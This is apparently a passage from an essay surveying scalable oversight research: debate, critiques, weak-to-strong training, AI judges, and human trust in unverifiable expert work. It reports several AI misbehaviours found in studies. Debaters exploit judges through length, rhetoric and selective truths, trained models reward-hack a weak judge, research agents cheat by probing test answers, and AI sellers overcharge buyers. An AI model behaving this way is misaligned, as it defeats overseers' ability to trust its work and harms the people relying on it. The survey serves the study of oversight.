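
Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that help a weaker judge evaluate the work of a stronger system. They hope these methods will keep working as AI systems improve.

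To test such a method, someone has to know which work is good. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the usual test, called sandwiching, which goes back to Ajeya Cotra in 2021 and Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022. A non-expert uses the method to supervise a capable AI, and an expert who took no part grades the result. Suppose an AI reads a whole scientific paper and answers questions about it for people who have seen only the abstract. These people judge 55% of its answers correctly on their own and 75% with a critic's help, while people who have read the whole paper judge 90% correctly. The critic has then closed 20 points of the 35-point gap between non-experts and experts.

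Sandwiching needs experts, so it can't directly test whether a method helps with the hard-to-supervise tasks that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

Later work has made the early results look less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) reanalysed data from earlier research that had been optimistic about simple forms of oversight. It found that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. In one of the paper's own experiments, people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right became more confident in its answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

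### Asking a critic for flaws

The simplest kind of help is a critique, in which one AI lists the faults it finds in another's work and the judge looks at each fault before deciding. William Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries, and Nat McAleese and colleagues showed the same for AI-written code in 2024. But such critics also invent problems, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better critics but produce work that is harder to criticise, so better critics won't necessarily leave the judge better off.

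If an AI critic invents a flaw, it does little harm as long as the judge can quickly see that the flaw isn't there. If she can't, she may send back good work or pay someone to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

A flaw can also be real but unimportant. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of research papers one criticism at a time, judging whether each was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. Overall scores can hide these differences, because two reviewers may give a paper the same score even though one exaggerated small faults and the other missed a serious one.

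### How a debate can make the judge's task smaller

In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to train AI systems whose work people can't check directly.

Suppose an AI adds up 1,048,576 receipts and reports the total. Its opponent says the total is wrong, and the judge has no time to add up a million numbers. The first AI must now give a separate total for each half of the receipts. If the two totals don't add up to its original answer, the judge can see the mismatch. If they do, but the original answer is wrong, the total for at least one half must be wrong too. The opponent picks that half, and the first AI splits it again. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single receipt, which the judge can read. If the original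 total was right, the first AI can answer every challenge truthfully and win.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that this saving extends to a very wide range of problems. If a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, there is a debate in which the judge needs to read at most log *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

The receipts work well because everyone agrees how the parts make up the whole, but nobody knows how to split "the second salon will succeed" into claims that add up in the same way. A dishonest debater might also make a persuasive argument that is too hard for the judge to evaluate, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a form of debate meant to reduce this risk while asking the human judge few questions.

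### Debates with AI judges

Elasky and colleagues tested a simple debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model generated an answer and an argument for it. The same model, given different instructions, acted as a critic and generated a response supporting or disputing the answer, with reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right, and the researchers compared its verdict with the true result. In the baseline, called "consultancy", the judge received only the first model's answer and argument.

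The table shows how much the debate changed the judges' macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct answers with a score for recognising incorrect ones. A judge who approves everything therefore scores badly. The table also shows, for a sample of the code-task transcripts, how many of the judge's correct verdicts came from checking the answer itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score (points) | Correct verdicts based on checking, consultancy | Same, debate |
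|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

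Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same.

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Both conditions held for the three pairs that improved and failed for the other two. This is still a hypothesis, because it rests on only five pairs and the ones that improved were also the more capable ones.

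The improvement came almost entirely from the critic's first message, so a single critique helped the judge about as much as a full debate and used fewer resources.

In the pairs that improved, the judges' scores ended up within three points of the critic's own. If the critic is honest, developers could therefore use its verdict directly and get about the same accuracy. They need a judge mainly because the critic might be wrong in ways the judge can catch, or might have a reason to mislead.

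### Training with a critic

Training against a weak judge can teach a model to exploit the judge's mistakes, as happened with the weak AI judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. The researchers trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge never saw the right answers, which the researchers kept for measuring the results.

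Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge also became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the debate version, the same model also played the critic, and its reward in that role was the share of the judge's votes that the solver didn't win. The judge then stayed about as accurate as at the start.

The best accuracy with debate was 74.7%, a modest gain over 72.6% without it, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues considered it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when a model has peaked and training should stop.

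The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of up to 150 words. They admit that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers put limits on them.

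### Debates with human judges

AI judges may not respond to arguments as people do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both with 100 pairs of statements. Each pair had one true and one false statement, and the pairs covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and then chose again. Another group heard a single AI argue for one of the statements, which could be the false one.

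Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who used the single AI. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be regression to the mean. It finished about nine points above the other group, but with roughly a hundred people in each group, chance could explain that difference. The results are still encouraging, although 42% of the people who read a debate chose the false statement afterwards.

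Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When the researchers grouped the judges and gave more weight to the confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate didn't help. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of the judgements were that confident. Someone using debates to supervise an AI could act on the confident verdicts and treat the rest as undecided.

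AI judges reading the same debates had very mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. So we can't learn much from experiments with AI judges about how well debate would work for the shop owner. An earlier experiment with people, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), tested debates about COVID-19 claims and reported smaller gains than Carro and colleagues did.

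Debaters can also win people over by the way they write. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as writing at greater length, using impressive jargon, slipping in a logical fallacy or trying to fix an early impression in the reader's mind. Sometimes this side was accusing the real culprit and sometimes an innocent person. Both sides were told to keep to the facts of the story.

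The tricks moved people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The study had too few readers to establish the effect of any one trick. Liu and colleagues had also kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an average debater's tricks might have less effect. But these debaters had no training in persuading people, and rewarding a system for winning would push it towards whatever works best.

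### True statements that mislead

A debater can influence the judge without deceiving her about the question being debated. Suppose the shop owner asks whether her booking system is ready to launch, and it is. The AI arguing for "yes" could point out that the system handles passwords carefully, or that a particular hosting company has a good record. Both arguments are true and either would win. If the AI always chooses the argument about the hosting company, she may buy hosting she doesn't need.

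A rule that rewards correct verdicts still leaves debaters free to choose which truths to present, in what order and how to frame them. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study this freedom mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their model, a debater reports a long series of probabilities, and its opponent can challenge any report that is too far from the truth. The debater can still shift each report slightly, for example upwards if some unrelated fact is true and downwards if it is false. Each shift reveals very little about that fact, but the total information grows with the number of rounds, and small shifts don't reduce the debater's chance of winning.

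One proposed remedy is for the opponent to also look for discrepancies that persist over many rounds. This makes persistent shifts riskier but gives the judge more work. The proof concerns information that a debater can slip into a debate, so it doesn't measure how far true but selective arguments could change a real person's mind.

### When the other side is much more capable

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model what happens as the gap in ability grows. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system trying to get past it, and rate both sides with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and its opponent's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the probability that the overseer wins is

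1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400)).

If their ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins about 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one game, and that skill may grow faster or slower than general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that a model below some level of general ability can't play the game properly, and that above that level its rating rises in a straight line with general ability until it can't play any better. The slope can differ between the two roles. In debates about a set of trivia questions with common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. In a game about hidden faults in code, general ability helped the side planting the faults more than the side looking for them.

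They then consider a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each work 80% of the time works only 51% of the time. Several small steps can still be better than one large one.

For a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps, the model predicts a success rate of 51.7% for debate. A judge who tossed a coin would win 50% of the debates, so the model predicts that debate would be almost no help at that gap. The predicted rates for the other three games are between 9.4% and 13.5%, but they aren't directly comparable with the rate for debate because random play in those games would almost never win.

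This estimate extends straight lines fitted to models from 2025 and earlier, and the results varied with the questions. On one set of reading questions, more capable judges did hardly any better. The estimate also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Training a strong model on a weak judge's verdicts

Critics and debaters are meant to improve the judge's verdicts. In weak-to-strong training, researchers instead train a strong model on verdicts they expect to contain mistakes, and try to keep it from copying those mistakes. This can work because the strong model may already be able to tell good work from bad and only need to learn that its trainers want good work. The weak judge's verdicts can teach it that if they are right often enough.

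Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. With a teacher that is right 60% of the time, a student that reaches 70%, and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

On this measure, AI agents scored 0.97 and two human researchers scored 0.23 in the Anthropic experiment. The experiment, described by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a very small language model as the teacher and a model with eight times as many parameters as the student. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days looking for better training methods, at a cost of about $18,000. One fairly simple method trained the student only on examples where the teacher's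 verdict fitted the patterns the student already saw in the text.

The best method also worked on mathematics and programming questions. Another method did well in mathematics but failed in programming. A third method improved the result by half a point, within the margin of error, when the researchers tried it with a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect they had not drawn out enough of the larger model's knowledge.

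The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. One was to change the answer to a single test question and see whether the total score went up, which revealed the correct answer. On programming questions, they ignored the weak teacher and ran the code to see if it worked.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose a teacher that did better than chance on all the tasks. The shop owner's verdicts on security are no better than chance, so a stronger model couldn't learn from them that she cares about security. The agents also improved their methods using scores based on correct answers, which nobody would have for a task without experts.

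### Whether AI judges can stand in for experts

The shop owner might also let an AI judge decide for her, as she would an engineer. This is reasonable to the extent that such judges agree with experts.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. The scientists read AI-written hypotheses about questions from their own recent papers and rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each one was, and whether they would want to pursue it. The researchers then gave three AI models the same instructions and rating scale.

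No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The scientists gave weak ideas low marks, while the AI judges rated almost everything as fairly good. Telling the AI judges to use the ends of the scale made little difference. They also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. On a nine-point scale, DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI-written hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and the scientists' hypotheses 6.20.

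The experts' ratings aren't a perfect standard either. Scientists preferred to pursue ideas that resembled their own work, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue any AI hypothesis, however highly they rated it. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about taste. The AI judges in this study are also much less capable than the models of late 2026.

Newer models have trouble even when there is a definite mistake to find. In *Tampered ML* (2026), frontier models compared two versions of a machine-learning experiment, one of which contained a planted flaw. They missed many of the flaws, and their verdicts depended partly on which version came first. They also favoured designs that were specific, transparent and conventional, even when the flaw lay in those features. A real reviewer would usually have a harder task, with several flaws to find and no sound version for comparison.

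AI judges do better when experts have trained them. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on scientists' preferences, and in biology it correctly predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more novel 69% of the time. Reviewers at scientific conferences agreed about which of two papers was better 61% of the time. The model seems to do better than a second expert would, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the reviewers judged whole papers, not single hypotheses.

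Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, had more success with AI-written news answers. They interviewed experts about how they judge such answers, turned their reasoning into written standards, and refined an AI judge until its verdicts matched the experts' labels. On answers it had not seen, the judge scored 0.86 out of 1 for matching the experts on neutrality, and 0.81 and 0.97 on two measures of source quality. Frontier models without these standards did much worse. This whitepaper comes from Forum AI, a company that builds such judges, and experts on news sourcing can explain what they look for.

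When experts have already judged many similar cases, an AI can apply their judgement to new ones with much less human effort. For example, a model can check thousands of booking systems against security engineers' standards. But the experts must be able to judge such cases well themselves.

### Who checks the critic?

According to the regress objection to scalable oversight, if the shop owner can't judge a program, it isn't obvious why she could judge an AI critic's opinion of it. She could ask a third AI to check the critic, but then she would have to trust the third.

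The usual reply, which builds on Christiano's point about confirming flaws, is that the critic only needs to point out flaws the judge can confirm. She then doesn't need to trust the critic, and a dishonest critic would gain nothing by inventing such a flaw. The table lists some flaws that this reply covers and some that it doesn't.

| Work | A flaw she can confirm | A flaw she can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
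| Booking system | Customers can skip the deposit | The card data has weak encryption |
| Sales analysis | The AI counted December twice | The method exaggerates small effects |
| Legal opinion | One of the cited cases doesn't exist | A court would probably read the clause differently |
| Plan for a second salon | Regular customers say they wouldn't cross the river | The town can't support another salon |

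The reply works when the critic can show her something, such as a result on the screen, a sum or a document. For the flaws in the last column, she has only the critic's word. The debate made no difference for judges in the same position in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, who treated the critic's view as testimony.

She also has to decide what to conclude when the critic finds nothing. Suppose 60 of every 100 programs are secure, and the critic objects to 80% of the insecure ones and 30% of the secure ones. It then passes 42 secure programs and 8 insecure ones. If she launches only the programs it passes, 84% of them will be secure, up from 60% without the critic, even if she understands none of its reasons.

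But the judge needs to know how often the critic is right, and she can't learn this from its arguments. Someone could measure it by planting flaws in sound programs and counting how many the critic finds, as Litvak did with psychology papers. With that count, she doesn't need a second judge to check the critic, and a third to check the second. The count is a good guide only if real flaws resemble the planted ones and the critic searches as thoroughly when it isn't being tested.

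A second AI is also less useful if it has the same blind spots as the first. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss debates after giving each judge either a true or a false belief about the subject. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6%. On panels of different models, they gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so mixing models may not explain all of the improvement. The results still suggest that the shop owner should get her critic from a different company than the one that built her booking system.

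People may also fail to confirm flaws even when they could. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that people who get a persuasive explanation with the answer might always defer to the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) measures this in people who check facts with an AI assistant. It counts them as relying on the assistant too little if they get an answer wrong when the assistant is right, and too much if a wrong assistant makes them do worse than they would have done alone.

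The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the errors planted in an AI judge's ratings. They had watched and scored every video themselves before they saw the AI's scores, and *EduPanel* excluded errors that an expert could find only with knowledge from outside the video. So the experts had the information they needed to catch the errors they missed.

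## Relying on experts whose work one cannot check

People relied on work they couldn't check long before AI. Patients under anaesthetic can't watch their surgeons, few clients could draft their own wills, and finance ministers act on forecasts they couldn't have calculated. The shop owner can't judge her dentist's fillings any more than she can judge code, but she still goes to the dentist. So the problem behind the objection to narrow targets may not be new.

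This is a reply to premise 4, that people can tell whether a wish was met only where they are competent to judge the work. People may not need to judge the work if they can judge its source.

### Telling a doctor from a quack

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates asks whether someone who knows no medicine could tell a real doctor from a pretender. He argues that testing a doctor means judging whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether what he does about them is right. Only another doctor could judge that, and Socrates says the same holds for other crafts.

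Early in the dialogue, Critias tells young Charmides that Socrates is a doctor, and believes he is playing a trick. A commentary on the dialogue observes, in the chapter *The Argument from Benefit*, that if Socrates is right, Critias couldn't have known whether his own claim was true.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) takes up Plato's problem in *Experts*. He imagines a novice who has no time to become an expert herself and must choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, the experts' interests and their track records. All five can also help her judge an AI system, but some are much less useful than they are for judging people, and one is more useful.

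### Arguments, agreement and credentials

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But she can notice when one expert answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first has greater expertise. Quick, smooth answers might also be a sign, though he warns that a well-coached witness can give them too.

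A quick, smooth answer from an AI is almost no evidence that the answer is right, because current systems respond fluently whether they are right or wrong. Points left unanswered may still be informative if a second AI is looking for them, but the experiments on debate showed that style can easily sway judges.

A second expert's agreement adds evidence if that expert would have disagreed had the first been wrong. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand followers repeating his claim add no evidence beyond the guru's own statement.

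Suppose the shop owner thinks her booking system is as likely to be secure as not, and asks an AI that gives the right answer 80% of the time in either case. If it says "secure", the odds that it is right are 4 to 1. If a second source also says "secure", she should multiply those odds by

P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong).

The table applies this rule to three possible second sources.

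| Second source | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Odds that the system is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent source, equally good | 80% | 20% | 16 to 1 |
| Another AI with some of the same blind spots | 90% | 60% | 6 to 1 |
| An exact copy of the first AI | 100% | 100% | 4 to 1 |

A thousand exact copies would leave the odds at 4 to 1. Developers usually build some randomness into a model's output, so real copies don't always give the same answer, and she could learn something from their disagreement. But if they all lack the same piece of knowledge, they will probably make the same mistake.

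The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may treat experts as independent unless she has a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. There seems to be even more reason for caution with AI models, since different companies train theirs on much of the same text.

Credentials are also a form of agreement, since established experts certify that a newcomer has mastered their methods. The nearest equivalent for an AI is a score on a benchmark or a professional exam. A law exam tests only a small part of what a lawyer needs, but it works fairly well for people because someone who can explain the law of leases almost certainly knows not to invent a court case. AI systems have passed such exams and still invented cases. An exam result also applies only to the version that took the exam, which the company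 may replace within months.

### Interests

If only one of two experts has a reason to lie, Goldman thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should trust the other. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies paid for by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. A novice can often find out who paid for a study even if she can't understand it.

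It is harder for a layperson to find out what interests shape an AI's advice than what interests shape a human expert's. The company that runs the AI may profit from selling her extra features, and she usually can't see the instructions the company has given it. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a layperson should do when every expert may have interests that conflict with hers, or when she doesn't know which ones do. He suspects this is the usual situation.

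### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get, and they also provide an answer to Plato. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. People who see many such predictions come true can conclude that the astronomer knows something they don't, without learning any astronomy. Similarly, a driver can see that her car runs again after a mechanic works on it, and a patient can see that she has recovered after treatment.

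One recovery is weak evidence of a doctor's expertise, because many patients get better anyway. But Goldman points out that there are thousands of medicines to choose from, so a doctor who keeps picking ones that work is unlikely to be guessing. Once novices have found a few real experts this way, they can also put some trust in the people those experts train or recommend.

For people, such records are often hard to get. A juror can't look up how often each expert witness has been right, and few surgeons perform as many as 3,000 operations of one kind in a career. An AI system is much easier to test. Its developers, or someone who doesn't trust them, can give it thousands of cases with known answers in a day and give its competitors the same cases. If it gets all of 3,000 randomly chosen cases right, the testers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one such case in a thousand.

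Testing one copy of an AI system tests every copy, because they are all the same. This is an advantage over human experts, since a hospital that checks one surgeon learns little about the next. But because the copies are the same, their agreement is almost no evidence that they are right.

The test cases still have to resemble the ones that users bring. Bean and colleagues found that chatbots working alone did far better on full written cases than members of the public did with the chatbots' help, so a patient who relied on the chatbots' scores would have expected far too much. The answers may also have been in an AI's training data, or the AI may work more carefully when it detects that it is being tested.

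A track record also requires that somebody eventually finds out whether the expert was right. Everyone notices a missed deadline or a wrong eclipse prediction, but a hole in the shop's security may stay hidden for years. So track records are easiest to collect for work whose failures are obvious, which is where people need them least.

### Goods whose quality the buyer never learns

Economists have studied markets in which buyers can't check an expert's work. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, explain that a buyer can judge clothes by inspecting them before she pays, and wine by drinking it afterwards. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a third kind of good, credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't fully judge even after using them. Their typical example was repairs. A driver whose car runs again can't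 tell whether it needed the new engine she paid for or only a new fuse.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways an expert seller can take advantage of a customer. He can do less than she needs (undertreatment), do more than she needs (overtreatment), or bill her for a more expensive service than he provided (overcharging). They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This is consistent with surgeons recommending fewer operations to people who can check their advice, though doctors may also differ from other patients in other ways.

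For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 28% of them recommended treatment anyway. Dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to do so, which suggests that some were filling empty appointments. Having more dentists nearby made no significant difference. In standard visits, dentists recommended unnecessary treatment less often when the patient appeared to have a higher social status.

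So the patients and clients in the "nothing new" reply don't always do well. When they do, it is partly because of rules that make cheating less attractive to experts, several of which Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss.

Liability makes the seller pay if the treatment fails. This discourages undertreatment, and a single fixed price for every job then prevents overcharging. But a badly repaired car may run for months, and when it breaks down, the cause may be something other than the repair, such as the owner's driving. Patients can also lie about whether they are still in pain.

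Verifiability means that the buyer can confirm which treatment she received, for example by asking the mechanic to put the old part in the boot of her car. The mechanic then gains nothing by lying about which repair the car needs, as long as he makes the same profit on each. If a small repair costs him $20 and a large one $60, he can charge $30 and $70 and earn $10 either way. But the buyer has to recognise the part, and many drivers couldn't tell an oil filter from an air filter.

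A third approach is to separate diagnosis from treatment. In many countries, doctors don't sell the drugs they prescribe, so they don't earn more by prescribing more.

All three could help the shop owner somewhat. A law could make the company behind her coding tool pay for stolen card numbers, although someone would first have to notice the theft and trace it to the tool. The tool could list the protections it had installed, but she might understand the list no better than the driver understands the filter. She could also pay for an inspection by a company that doesn't sell repairs. Such a company has less reason to invent problems, but she still has to choose one that can spot real problems.

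The shop owner's position is also worse than the standard theory assumes. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, a buyer can see afterwards whether the problem is still there, as a driver can when her car still won't start. The shop owner may never find out that strangers can access her customer list.

Theory predicts that, under certain conditions, either liability or verifiability is enough to make a market for expert services efficient. In an experiment with 936 people, Dulleck and colleagues found that liability made a crucial difference and verifiability only a small one. Letting sellers build a reputation also did little.

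### AI as the seller

Two recent studies put AI into the same experimental market. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be small or big, and solving it is worth 10 to her. The seller knows which it is. A cheap treatment costs him 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs him 6 and solves both. Sellers announce their prices, and each buyer either picks a seller or stays out of the market and receives 1.6.

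In Erlei and Meub's *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), copies of GPT-5.1 played both buyers and sellers. In one-round markets with no rules, sellers without a stated goal always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, and the buyers did not take part. When sellers were liable, every buyer took part, though sellers without a stated goal still overcharged when they could.

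Over 16 rounds, prices fell and almost all the buyers entered the market, but the sellers kept cheating. Buyers focused on the low prices and ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers. Reputation had no consistent effect. When sellers were instructed to maximise their own earnings, buyers earned a total of $55 if they could recognise sellers from round to round and $160 if sellers were anonymous. Buyers would have earned about $102 by staying out of the market. When sellers had no stated goal, buyers earned more with recognisable sellers ($184) than with anonymous ones ($103).

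A single sentence in the instructions changed the sellers' behaviour far more. Sellers told to care only about fairness, or only about both sides' total earnings, almost stopped cheating in the one-round games, apart from some overtreatment. The game was artificial, and the researchers had told GPT-5.1 to act as a participant and find a strategy, so its behaviour may not be a good guide to how it would treat a real customer. But the result suggests that a buyer would benefit from seeing the seller's instructions.

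In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) tested this with human buyers. Without liability, people were generally less willing to approach AI sellers than human ones, yet the AI sellers earned substantially more, at the buyers' expense. Erlei then let human sellers hand their decisions to an AI and choose its goal. Many chose to maximise everyone's total earnings rather than only their own. When buyers could see the goal, they went to these sellers in large numbers, and the market did better than one with only humans. This advantage disappeared when the goal was hidden.

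A human mechanic can't show a customer his motives in this way. The buyers in the experiment could trust the disclosures, but Erlei thinks real markets may need regulation to make them credible. The sellers in both studies also diagnosed every problem perfectly. Disclosing an AI's goal can help a buyer avoid a dishonest one, but it doesn't protect her from an honest AI's mistakes.

### A disputed air conditioner

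Buyers can also miss a flaw when nobody is cheating them. John Wentworth's favourite example was the single-hose portable air conditioner, which many buyers rate highly. *Two-Hose Units in Residential Applications* (Thompson, 2007) explains that such a unit cools its hot parts with air from the room and then blows that air outside, so warm air has to leak into the house to replace it. A two-hose unit cools those parts with outdoor air instead.

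Wentworth believed that buyers would gladly pay for a second hose if they understood this. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022), he describes adding a cardboard hose to his own unit and hanging thermometers around the room. He had predicted that a second hose would increase the gap between outdoor and indoor temperatures by at least 50%, and probably by about 100%. Paul Christiano had predicted an increase of 33% to 43%.

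| Fan speed | Room cooler than outdoors, one hose | Room cooler than outdoors, two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |

Both men were wrong by this measure. But the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the air conditioner off, so much of the gap was not due to the machine. Wentworth then compared the room's temperature with its temperature in that control test. With the fan on high, one hose had cooled it by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, which is close to his original guess. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he chose it after seeing the results. Subtracting 13.1°F from the gaps in the table instead gives 5.6°F of cooling with one hose and 9.1°F with two, or about 1.6 times as much.

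A hose costs about $20 and the unit $300 to $500, so Wentworth stood by his view that buyers were missing something. He also complained that the US Department of Energy's official rating makes single-hose units look much better than they are. If he is right, the rating misled buyers who relied on it.

One commenter, who had designed consumer products, was annoyed that Wentworth kept his conclusion after his prediction failed. The commenter calculated that the air conditioner had cooled the room to about 66°F with one hose, already cooler than most people want. Shops sell both kinds, and some customers prefer a cheaper or simpler machine. Wentworth replied that companies follow their profits, and that the problem is what their customers fail to notice.

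Professional testers give each side some support. Your Best Digs' *The Best Portable Air Conditioners* reports little benefit from a second hose at 80–90°F, a range that covers the temperatures outside Wentworth's flat. It also reports that above 95°F a single-hose unit will heat the room, while a two-hose unit can still cool it. RTINGS' *Black+Decker BPACT12HWT Air Conditioner Review* (2026) says the single hose hurts performance and efficiency but makes the machine more compact.

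This suggests that buyers may be able to judge how well a machine works in an ordinary summer, but not in a heatwave. Someone who leaves a five-star review in a mild June has felt the cool air, but she hasn't seen how the machine compares with others in extreme heat.

Wentworth concluded that if most buyers miss flaws that take some physics to see, there are probably also flaws that nobody sees because nobody yet knows enough. He expects these unseen flaws to be the main source of catastrophic risk from AI. His test can't show how common they are, because it concerned a flaw that he had noticed himself and whose size people could debate using thermometer readings.

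### Someone has to check

The air conditioner's buyers didn't need to understand condensers, because testers could measure the cooling for them. Testers could help the shop owner in the same way. Suppose security engineers attack a random sample of 300 booking systems built by her coding tool and break into 12. She can then estimate that her own system has about a 4% chance of a hole they would have found, with a range of roughly 2% to 7%. She can do this without inspecting anything herself, even if the engineers have never seen her program.

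One audit could serve every customer of the tool, so it would cost each very little. The company would have to repeat it whenever the tool changed. The engineers would also have to know what share of the holes they miss, because if they find only half, the true figure is about 8%. They could estimate this share by planting some holes themselves. The audit would cover typical customers, so a psychotherapist with unusual privacy needs would learn less from it.

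Premise 4 is therefore too strong. The shop owner can have good reason to believe that her wish was met even if she is not competent to judge the work. But this requires that someone is competent to judge enough of the tool's other work, and that she has reason to trust what they report. Her trust in the engineers can rest partly on things she can see, such as a demonstration in which they open another shop's customer list.

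A minister who relies on economic forecasters can check how last year's forecasts turned out. She may not be able to do the same with an AI that advises her on whether it is safe to release a new and much more capable AI system, because there may be no comparable past cases. By the time events show whether the advice was right, it may be too late to change the decision.

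## Whether narrow targets face the same verification problem as ambitious ones

A company that asks an AI whether its next model is safe to release wants the answer this month. The request is an immediate wish, but checking the answer may be as hard as checking whether an AI has served people's long-run values. If many immediate wishes are like this, ease of checking is a much weaker reason to prefer narrow targets.

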